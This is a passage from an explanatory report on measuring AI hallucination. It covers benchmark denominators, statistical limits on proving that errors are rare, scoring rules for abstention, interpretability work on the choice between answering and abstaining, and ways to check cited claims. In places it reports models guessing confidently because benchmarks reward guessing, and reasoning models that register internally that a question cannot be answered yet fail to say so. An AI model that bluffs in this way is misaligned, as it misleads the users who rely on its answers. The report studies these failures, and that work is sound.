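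Other leading models still guess much more. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions and its hallucination rate was about 69%. Claude Opus 5.5, at the setting where it got 66% right, must have been wrong on about 20% or more, because a lower error rate would have put its net score among the top three. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44, on the older version in September, but that doesn't give its error rate, because a model could score 44 with 64% right and 20% wrong, or with 50% right and 6% wrong.

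The press has mixed these numbers up. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate and cites its net score, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate well below the 11% on Artificial Analysis' own page. The 4.2% is close to both Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions and Argon's hallucination rate. Voss may have divided by a different total, taken another model's figure or used a later update.

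Summarisation tests measure faithfulness to a supplied text. The best-known one comes from the company Vectara, which keeps its articles private. According to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page, the current test covers more than 7,700 articles of between 50 and 24,000 words, and an automatic detector judges the summaries. The test also tracks how often a model answers and how long its summaries are, presumably because a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles or writing very little. Vectara's researchers saw limitations in such detectors, and their *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes instead using a language model that judges from examples of hallucinations labelled by people. Rates on easy summarisation can be very low. Live in the Future gives a second-hand best figure of 0.7%.

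Rates on HalluHard are much higher. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% and GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode 53.8%. With search, the averages fell to 30.2% and 38.2%, but Claude's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both models date from late 2025, and current ones may well do better.

### Why these rates don't belong on one line

The same family of models can have a very low or very high hallucination rate depending on the test. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, even without browsing. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5 without browsing had a rate of 91.1%. LongFact's questions are about topics that the web covers thoroughly. HalluHard's questions require details that often appear only in the full text of a paper, and a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't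 support it.

| Test | Task | What counts as a hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | A wrong answer | All questions, in OpenAI's usage |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert questions, from memory | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summaries of supplied articles | Content that the article doesn't support | Summaries |
| HalluHard | Long answers with citations | A claim whose source is wrong or doesn't support it | Claims, or whole answers for programming |

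The tests can also disagree about which models are better. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models against artificial worlds with known facts. On the hardest part of its grid test, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 17.8%, while OpenAI's much older o3 did slightly better than both. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience is much larger. The *HalluWorld* rates aren't typical, because the researchers built this subset from cases where at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time.

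News articles often run such numbers together anyway. 張 (2026), in *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?"), opens with a fall in the "overall" rate from 38% in 2021 to 8.2%, then mentions rates of 0.7% to 1.9% for top models on particular benchmarks and 30.2% with web search, which is HalluHard's figure for Claude Opus 4.5. No overall rate exists for these figures to estimate. Rates can show a trend only if they are measured with the same questions, judge and denominator, and even AA-Omniscience no longer meets that condition because its version changed.

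### What a low average leaves out

A test that does match the task still gives only an average, and the number of errors that reach people also depends on volume. A service that makes a million factual claims a day, 0.1% of them false, puts out about 1,000 false claims daily. If a better model cuts the rate to a tenth while use grows twentyfold, the number of false claims doubles. Something like this may have happened in the courts. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, though models had improved in the meantime. (The count also depends on how hard people look.)

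Users may also check less carefully as errors become rarer, so a more accurate model can leave more errors unnoticed. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches 95% of the errors. Then 0.5% of all answers are unnoticed errors. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, but the user trusts it more and catches just 20% of the errors, that share rises to 0.8%.

Errors also cluster by topic. A system might be wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions and 40% of obscure ones. If obscure questions made up 1% of the total, the average error rate would be only about 0.5%, but somebody asking obscure questions about a little-known disease would still get wrong answers 40% of the time. The average also depends on who is asking. If 10% of the questions from a group of specialists were obscure, the same system would be wrong about 4% of the time for that group.

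Measured results also vary by field. On HalluHard, the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode ranged from 32.2% on programming to 75.3% on research questions. Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. A firm that picked a model by its overall score could easily pick the wrong one for its field.

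Fan and colleagues tested the effect of obscurity with 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and struggled more with the real ones. The researchers guess that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves enough to make a model attempt an answer. If so, a test made only of fake titles will overstate how reliably a model abstains when it lacks the answer.

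Most tests also count all errors equally. Under AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, answering "1.5" when the right version of a software library is 1.5.0 counts as incorrect, as does naming the wrong county for a farm in a court case. Real errors differ in cost far more than these two do. Suppose system A makes a £10 mistake in 1% of its answers and system B makes a £10,000 mistake in 0.01%. System B has a hundredth of A's error rate, but its errors cost an average of £1 per answer, compared with 10p for A. Some tests do account for severity. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

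### Proving that errors are rare

Very low rates are also hard to establish. Suppose a vendor claims that at most one answer in 10,000 is wrong, and a tester checks n independent answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, a clean run like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When the error rate p is small, the chance of n correct answers in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 answers with no errors, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no errors, about 47,000 with one error, or about 63,000 with two.

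The system's true error rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 checks without an error only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so about 74% of the time.

The public tests are too small to establish very low error rates. A perfect score on all 6,000 questions of the original AA-Omniscience would put the upper bound on a model's error rate at 1 in 2,000, and a perfect score on Vectara's 7,700 articles would put it at about 1 in 2,600. Both tests suit their purpose, which is to compare models that make many mistakes.

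Checking 30,000 claims by hand would take about 2,500 hours at the pace of the two students who checked claims for HalluHard. They needed around ten hours for about 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first. An automatic judge is much faster, but if it wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, it will flag about 300 claims in a set of that size with no errors, and somebody will have to check them.

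The 3/n rule also assumes that the checks are independent, but claims from the same conversation are not. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a conversation's first turn reappeared in later turns. If errors within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, checking 15 claims from it would give a tester about as much information as checking six claims from separate conversations. The sample must also resemble real use, because 30,000 error-free answers about capital cities would not show how often a model makes errors about case law.

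The result also doesn't carry over automatically to the next model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four developers between 9 and 18 November. A firm that moves to a new model has to count errors again, unless it has another reason to think the new one is no worse.

### Comparison with human error

For many tasks, a model would be good enough if it made fewer errors than people do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that models may already hallucinate less than people, though in more surprising ways. A fair test would give people and models the same questions, the same access to sources and the same freedom to say "I don't know", and would use the same denominator for both error rates.

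Whether a person or a model has the lower error rate could depend on the total that wrong answers are divided by. An ordinary person who took AA-Omniscience would presumably know very few of the answers and would say so most of the time. That person would have a far lower accuracy than any leading model, and quite possibly a lower hallucination rate. Counting wrong answers as a share of those attempted might favour the model again, because the few answers the person gave could easily be wrong.

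Most human scores on AI benchmarks don't measure hallucination. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, experts with PhDs get 65% right and skilled non-experts 34%, even with web access, as Artificial Analysis notes. But GPQA is multiple choice, so someone with no idea still has to pick an option, and a wrong pick is not a false statement presented as fact. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5.5 matched or beat human professionals in 84.9% of comparisons, according to Live in the Future. But GDPval compares whole pieces of work, and a report with an invented figure in it can still win.

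A rough comparison using SimpleQA is more favourable to Amodei's view. People wrote its questions and answers, and about 3% of the benchmark is wrong. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, with web search, gets 95.1% right. At most 4.9% of its answers are therefore marked wrong, some of them because of errors in the answer key. On short questions with settled answers, a model with a search engine may be about as accurate as careful people, although the people had the advantage of choosing the questions.

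HalluHard compares its automatic judge with two students on the same task, deciding whether a source supports a claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. On whether the reference itself was right, the judge did better, at 97.0% against the students' 93.5%. These measures aren't quite equivalent, because each student helped form the consensus used to assess the judge, and ten answers are a very small sample. At most, the results suggest that people were still somewhat better at the part that requires reading a paper closely. Neither they nor anything else here can settle whether models hallucinate less than people in general.

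Equal error rates could still do different amounts of damage. If a thousand lawyers each misremember 1% of precedents, they will mostly misremember different ones, and a colleague or an opponent has a fair chance of noticing, but if they all consult the same model, they may all get the same false precedent. The relevant human error rate is also the one that remains after ordinary precautions. Lawyers may well misremember cases more often than a chatbot, but they normally look a case up before they cite it.

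## Reliable abstention

A system can make fewer errors without learning anything new by declining to answer questions it would probably get wrong. To judge whether it does this reliably, we need a rule for when it should answer and a way to measure how well it follows that rule.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

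p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero whenever p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

L is the error penalty and t the confidence threshold. A model that wants the best score should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t, and otherwise abstain. Take a model with an 80% chance of getting a date right:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
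| 1 | 50% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Abstain |

An examiner can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the incentive is easier to see. If an abstention gets 75% of the credit, guessing gives a higher expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

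The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* dealt with pattern recognition, where a machine that reads printed characters, for example, can reject a smudged one instead of classifying it. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a fixed threshold, and worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Designers had to build the penalty for errors into such machines, but users can state it in a language model's prompt.

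### Error against coverage

Each threshold gives a system one level of coverage and one error rate, and lowering the threshold traces out a curve. Suppose a system faces 100 questions and accurately estimates that 40 of its answers each have a 95% chance of being right, 20 have an 80% chance, 20 have a 60% chance, and 20 have a 20% chance.

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of answered |
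|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| 75% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 17.5% |
| 0% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the second gives the error-coverage curve. It shows a user who accepts one wrong answer in ten that this system will answer 60% of their questions. The best point on the curve depends on L. With L = 3, the four rows score 32, 36, 24 and −20 points, so the 75% threshold scores highest, as the formula predicts.

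A second system also gets 70 answers right out of 100, but gives every answer a 70% chance of being right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its curve is flat, because 30% of its answers are wrong however few it gives. With L = 3 it should decline every question. A third system might rank its answers exactly as the first does but overstate its confidence in all of them. Its curve is as good as the first system's, but a nominal threshold of 75% lets in answers that have only a 60% chance of being right. A developer can fix this fairly easily by checking which stated confidence corresponds to 75% in practice and setting the threshold there, but moving the threshold can't fix the second system, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

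### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0. The threshold is then also zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses and no chance if it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing the likeliest answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. If there are finitely many plausible responses and at least one is correct, then at least one must have some probability of being correct.

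Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so a bluff may still score higher than an honest refusal. Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also reports calibration error, but they point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero.

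Some newer scores penalise errors. Anthropic reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6 of the same kind as AA-Omniscience's. Both scores set the penalty L at 1 for every question, however much harm an error would do.

### The experiment with two answers

Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, in which each question comes with the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. To test its effect, they took a simple method of reducing hallucination and examined which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt it.

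The method has a model answer the same question twice, independently, and then judge whether the two answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. Kalai and colleagues ran this in February 2026 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all at default settings, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers.

They began with a closed rubric, meaning that the prompt contained the question and nothing about scoring. Accuracy fell for all four models. The published scores at L = 1 also make it possible to work out the share of wrong answers, since that score is simply the share right minus the share wrong:

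| Model | Right, single answer | Right, two compared | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, two compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the method removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and about 7 of its right ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, this improves GPT-5's score when a wrong answer loses at least a quarter of a point. Gemini lost the most right answers for each wrong one removed, so its score improves only when the penalty is a little over half a point. All four models would still score lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

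With an open rubric, the prompt stated the credit for abstaining, at thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). The method now improved the score of every model at every penalty. The scores for the two lowest penalties were:

| Model | L = 0, single | L = 0, two compared | L = 1, single | L = 1, two compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
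| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The gain at L = 0 was obtained with a slightly different method. Abstaining is pointless there, so the judge picked the better of the two answers instead of checking that they agreed. An open rubric allows this change because the prompt states the scoring rule.

Telling Claude to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so ordinary accuracy had understated what a cautious model knew. A comparison of two smaller models showed the same problem. Without a rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the prompt told both to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

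Without the method, all four frontier models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. The average score is positive exactly when the share of attempted answers that are right exceeds the stated threshold t. At L = 3, then, the models were told to answer only if they were more than 75% confident, but fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right. They nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little.

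The experiment supports the claim about incentives, because a developer who cared about an open-rubric score would have a reason to adopt the method, while one who cared about accuracy would have a reason not to. That developers would change what they train for is still a prediction. The method also misses many errors. Under the closed rubric, the answers that passed the comparison were still wrong about 13% of the time for Gemini and 37% for Claude. Comparing answers works well when a model guesses at random, because two random birthdays will match once in 365 attempts. But if a model has learned a false date and gives it nine times in ten, the two answers will match on that date at least 81% of the time.

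### What "reliable" has to include

A model that abstains reliably gives few wrong answers and few needless refusals, and it adjusts its threshold for answering when the stakes change. It also does all this on questions unlike those its developers tested. A model can do well on any one of these criteria and badly on the rest.

A refusal is needless when the answer's chance of being right was above the threshold. In the invented system above, a threshold of 75% means declining 40 questions, 16 of which the system would have answered correctly. Those refusals weren't needless, because each answer had at most a 60% chance of being right. A tester can judge that chance only over many similar questions.

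*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared two ways of making models abstain and found that they failed in different cases. It tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten questions could be answered from the supplied text. The others had no answer in the text, came with only loosely related text, had two sources that disagreed, or came from a user who demanded a confident reply. One method instructed the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. This cut GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 30% of all questions to zero, but GPT-4o also declined one of the ten answerable questions.

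The other approach was a gate outside the model, which blocks an answer when

1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

A is the share of three attempts that agree, P measures how far the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate let through every answerable question. It also let GPT-4o give a definite answer to seven of the ten questions whose sources disagreed. The model kept answering from the same source, so its answers were consistent, stable and well matched to the text. Combining both approaches brought GPT-4o's hallucinations back to zero, but the one needless refusal remained.

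These results are illustrations more than measurements, because there were only ten questions of each kind. Hintsanen's larger test used 100 questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that were true. The gate blocked 98% to 100% of answers, but blocking every answer would have earned a perfect score, so the result is less informative than it looks.

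*Twin Worlds* (2026) targets wrong answers that a model gives consistently. It tests for equivariance, which means that a known change in the evidence produces a matching change in the answer. For example, if a passage says that Ann hired Bob and a tester swaps the names, the answer to "who did the hiring?" should change from Ann to Bob. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't take its answer from the passage.

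### Benchmarks of questions without answers

The best-known test of abstention, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), compiles 20 datasets of questions that nobody should answer as they stand and tests 20 models on them. Some questions have no known answer or leave out information that the answer depends on. Others have a false premise, ask for an opinion, or have an answer that has changed since training. One type is an ordinary school mathematics problem with a necessary number removed.

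They found that larger models did little better, and that further training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that training targets. One likely reason is that such training usually rewards a final answer that matches a key, which is again L = 0 scoring. The models are now old, but later work has revisited the result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the damage to abstention is reversible.

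Deciding what counts as an abstention takes some judgement. The instructions to the automatic grader in that last paper include the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A model can pass by refusing, or by pointing out the mistaken assumption and answering a corrected question. For an opinion question, it can pass by explaining that there is no single objective answer. These replies are better than "I don't know", and a benchmark that searched only for those words would miss them.

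Newer benchmarks are designed to show why a model fails. According to the survey of earlier work in *EARS* (2026), RefusalBench rewords answerable questions in controlled ways to make them unanswerable, and results on ConfuseBench show that models struggle to identify the source of their uncertainty. Identifying the source matters because a model should ask for clarification when the question is vague but search when a fact is missing.

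An unanswerable question differs from an answerable one whose answer the model doesn't know, and a model could learn to spot missing premises while still inventing birthdays. *PhantomBench* (2026) tries to connect the two by testing models on concepts that don't exist. It reports evidence that their behaviour on these is a reliable proxy for their behaviour on rare real ones. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on invented titles than on obscure real ones, which seems to conflict with this. Both findings could be right if the models that most often make up answers about invented concepts also do so most often about rare real ones. A test using invented concepts would then rank the models correctly but overstate how readily all of them abstain on real ones.

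### Training a model to know its chances

Developers can build the threshold rule into training. One ingredient is a reward for honest confidence. Let a model state a probability q that its answer is right, and charge it (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If the true chance is p, the average charge is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

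and this is smallest when q = p. With a true chance of 70%, a model that says 70% is charged 0.21 on average, one that says 50% is charged 0.25, and one that claims certainty is charged 0.30.

The Brier score alone has the same loophole that Kalai and colleagues found in calibration error, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a correct answer closes the loophole. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability truthfully.

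*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains models to abstain using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. Each training prompt includes a sentence about risk that encodes the reward for abstaining, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, these values correspond to error penalties from 0.25 to 4, so this training amounts to practice on open rubrics. Testing such a model at L = 9, outside that range, would still be worthwhile. Abstain-R1, another method described in *EARS*, rewards the model for asking a useful follow-up question as well as for declining.

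### Conformal abstention

The threshold rule needs an accurate estimate of p. Conformal methods can do without one. A developer collects n questions with known answers, gives each of the system's answers some score for confidence, and counts how many wrong answers would get through at each threshold. Any score will do. *Mitigating LLM hallucinations via conformal abstention*, a 2024 paper by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, has the model judge how similar its own repeated answers are. The developer then sets the lowest threshold at which

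(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate they are willing to accept. The chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most α. With 999 test questions and an α of 5%, the threshold can let through up to 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next question is also one the system gets wrong.

This guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is. With a useless score, the system has to decline nearly every question to meet the limit. But the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those declined, so a system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% limit.

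The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the next question could just as well have been one of the n test questions. If a hospital calibrates a system on questions from its doctors and then opens it to patients, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the assumption is met, the guarantee applies to an average over questions and possible test sets, so errors can still cluster on a few topics.

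### Inside the decision to answer

Some of the information needed for abstention seems to be present inside models that fail to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten fairly small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before they produced the first word of a reply. At that point a model has a score for every possible next token. Their "commit-abstain margin" is the highest score of any token that could begin a substantive answer minus the highest score of any that could begin a deferral, such as "Insufficient evidence". The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

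The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. Yet 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, meaning the model was set to answer them. This share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) and each MLP sublayer (a part that processes information at one position). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to close every gate and, separately, to open every gate. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering, and parts whose gates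 stayed shut despite the pressure to open promote abstention. These made up a median of 5.2% of the parts examined. The parts that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network and build up a lead that the later parts, which promote abstention, often fail to overturn.

Turning up the late signal didn't fix this. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting parts by as much as 1,000 hardly changed how often models answered unanswerable questions, whereas amplifying the other group tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals. A small classifier trained on the activity of the whole circuit did help. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, with 2.5 times fewer needless refusals. The gains carried over to benchmarks it hadn't trained on and to models of 27 to 35 billion parameters.

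Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than knowledge. That fits the questions they tested, which either had no definite answer or lacked the text needed to answer them. It less clearly fits questions that look normal but ask for a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. They also studied only models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

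### Would anyone use it?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, responded to the OpenAI preprint in September 2025 by arguing that the industry has little financial reason to fix hallucination. He argued that people used to confident answers would leave a chatbot that kept saying it didn't know, and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computing for every question. Tangermann reported the argument under a blunter headline than necessary, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*.

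There is little evidence either way about how users react to abstention. Commercial models already decline many hard questions. In the figures above, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of SimpleQA without being told to, and GPT-5-mini nearly two thirds. But SimpleQA is full of obscure facts that few people ask about, and the figures don't measure how customers felt. Xing's point is strongest against a single strict threshold for everyone. Someone settling a pub argument may be happy with L = 0.5, where the model answers anything with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A model can also label its answer as a guess, although Kalai and colleagues would rather withhold the answer in many applications because some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

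Kalai and colleagues' experiment cost $2,778.56, or roughly three cents a question across four models, 4,326 questions and five sets of instructions. That paid for two answers and a comparison, with the second answer and the comparison making up at least half the cost. A law firm could easily afford this, but a free service with a hundred million questions a day would pay about $3 million a day, so Xing has a point about such services. Cheaper methods exist. Training a model to abstain moves most of the cost to the developer, who pays it once, and Nguyen and colleagues' classifier uses activity that the model already produces.

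The threshold rule depends on how likely the model is to be right, not on whether the case is new, so it avoids Bowen Xu's objection that a system which declines every new case gives up generalising. A model may never have seen the sum 14,159 + 26,535 and still be almost certain to get it right. Xu's doubt about error detectors does apply, because estimating p also requires generalising, and the conformal guarantee fails in the same circumstances. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier succeeded on new benchmarks, which is mildly encouraging, but a new benchmark is less novel than the prompts users will write in future.

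Kalai and colleagues concede a last difficulty themselves. Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with an open rubric doesn't look much like ordinary use. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still fail to abstain when it should if nobody states one. Companies could partly solve this by setting a threshold in the standing instructions they normally write when they build a product on a language model, though choosing one for medicine or law is a separate, hard question.

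A general chatbot has to infer how harmful an error would be. In its published guidance for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. A question about how many tablets are safe for a small child makes it fairly clear that an error could be harmful, even if the user specifies no penalty. A benchmark could vary hidden penalties with the question and measure whether a model becomes more careful when it should. Kalai and colleagues suggest something similar, but someone would first have to decide how much more to penalize a wrong dose than a wrong acronym.

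## Outputs that can be checked

A system that declines to answer doubtful questions still gets some answers wrong, and the wrong answers look like the right ones. Under the fourth criterion, these errors are acceptable as long as checking catches them before anyone relies on them.

Suppose a fraction e of a system's claims are wrong, and checking catches a fraction k of the wrong ones. The share of claims that are wrong and get through is

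e × (1 − k)

By this criterion, a model that errs more often can be better if its errors are easier to catch. But k depends on the reader as well as the system, because errors are caught only if someone checks for them.

### Checking a cited claim

Suppose a model writes that a 2019 trial of 412 patients found that a certain drug cut relapses by 30%, and cites a journal article. Checking this takes four steps.

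1. Isolate the claim. The sentence makes separate claims about the trial's date, size and result, and any of them could be wrong. If the next sentence is "It also caused fewer side effects", the checker has to work out what "it" is and what the comparison is with.
2. Confirm that the source exists. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that anyone can look up. The title and authors must match too, because an invented reference can carry the DOI of some other paper.
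3. Confirm that the source supports the claim. Perhaps the article reports the 30% reduction only for patients under 40.
4. Judge whether the source is right. The journal may have retracted the article, or larger trials may have contradicted it. The overruled abortion case that LexisNexis's tool relied on fails at this step.

If 95% of cited sources exist, 80% of those support the claim, and 95% of the supporting sources are right, then about 72% of claims pass every check. Of the roughly 28 failures in every 100 claims, only five involve a source that doesn't exist, so a program that only checks whether sources exist would miss the other 23.

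An older study gives some idea of how often language models get references wrong. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Among GPT-4's references to real works, 24% had a substantive error, such as a wrong date or author.

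In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check whether the citations in answers from four AI search engines supported the text. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. People also tended to rate answers as more useful when the citations were worse. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues automated the same kind of check for medical questions. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it gave, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

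All these models are now old, and invented references have probably become rarer since. Support may be improving more slowly, because much newer models still did badly on HalluHard even with search. None of these studies includes the fourth step, which needs somebody who knows the field.

### Lookups, tests and proofs

Some checks require much less judgement. A program can look up a case number, a DOI or the name of a software package in a register and get a definite answer. That answer can still mislead. If an attacker registers a package under a name that models tend to invent, the lookup succeeds and the user installs hostile code.

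Users can also misread what an entry in a register means. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the problems were marked "open" on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The solutions GPT-5 found were real, but they weren't new, because they came from existing papers that Bloom had missed.

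Running code against tests checks its behaviour only on the inputs tested. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but gets 1900 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the same model writes both the function and the tests, it may well leave the century rule out of both.

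A formal proof can cover every year at once. Lean is a programming language in which a user writes a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. A Lean proof that the function agrees with the calendar rule for every year would rule out the mistake about 1900. But somebody has to write the calendar rule in Lean first. If they forget the century exception, the kernel will accept a proof that the faulty function is correct.

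| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a register | The entry exists | Whether it is the right entry and supports the claim |
| Running tests | The code works on the tested inputs | Every other input |
| Lean proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| A second model as judge | The judge found no fault | Anything the judge misjudged |

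### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They are grouped into 372 families, each of which can include a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts and warned that some of the others could contain errors.

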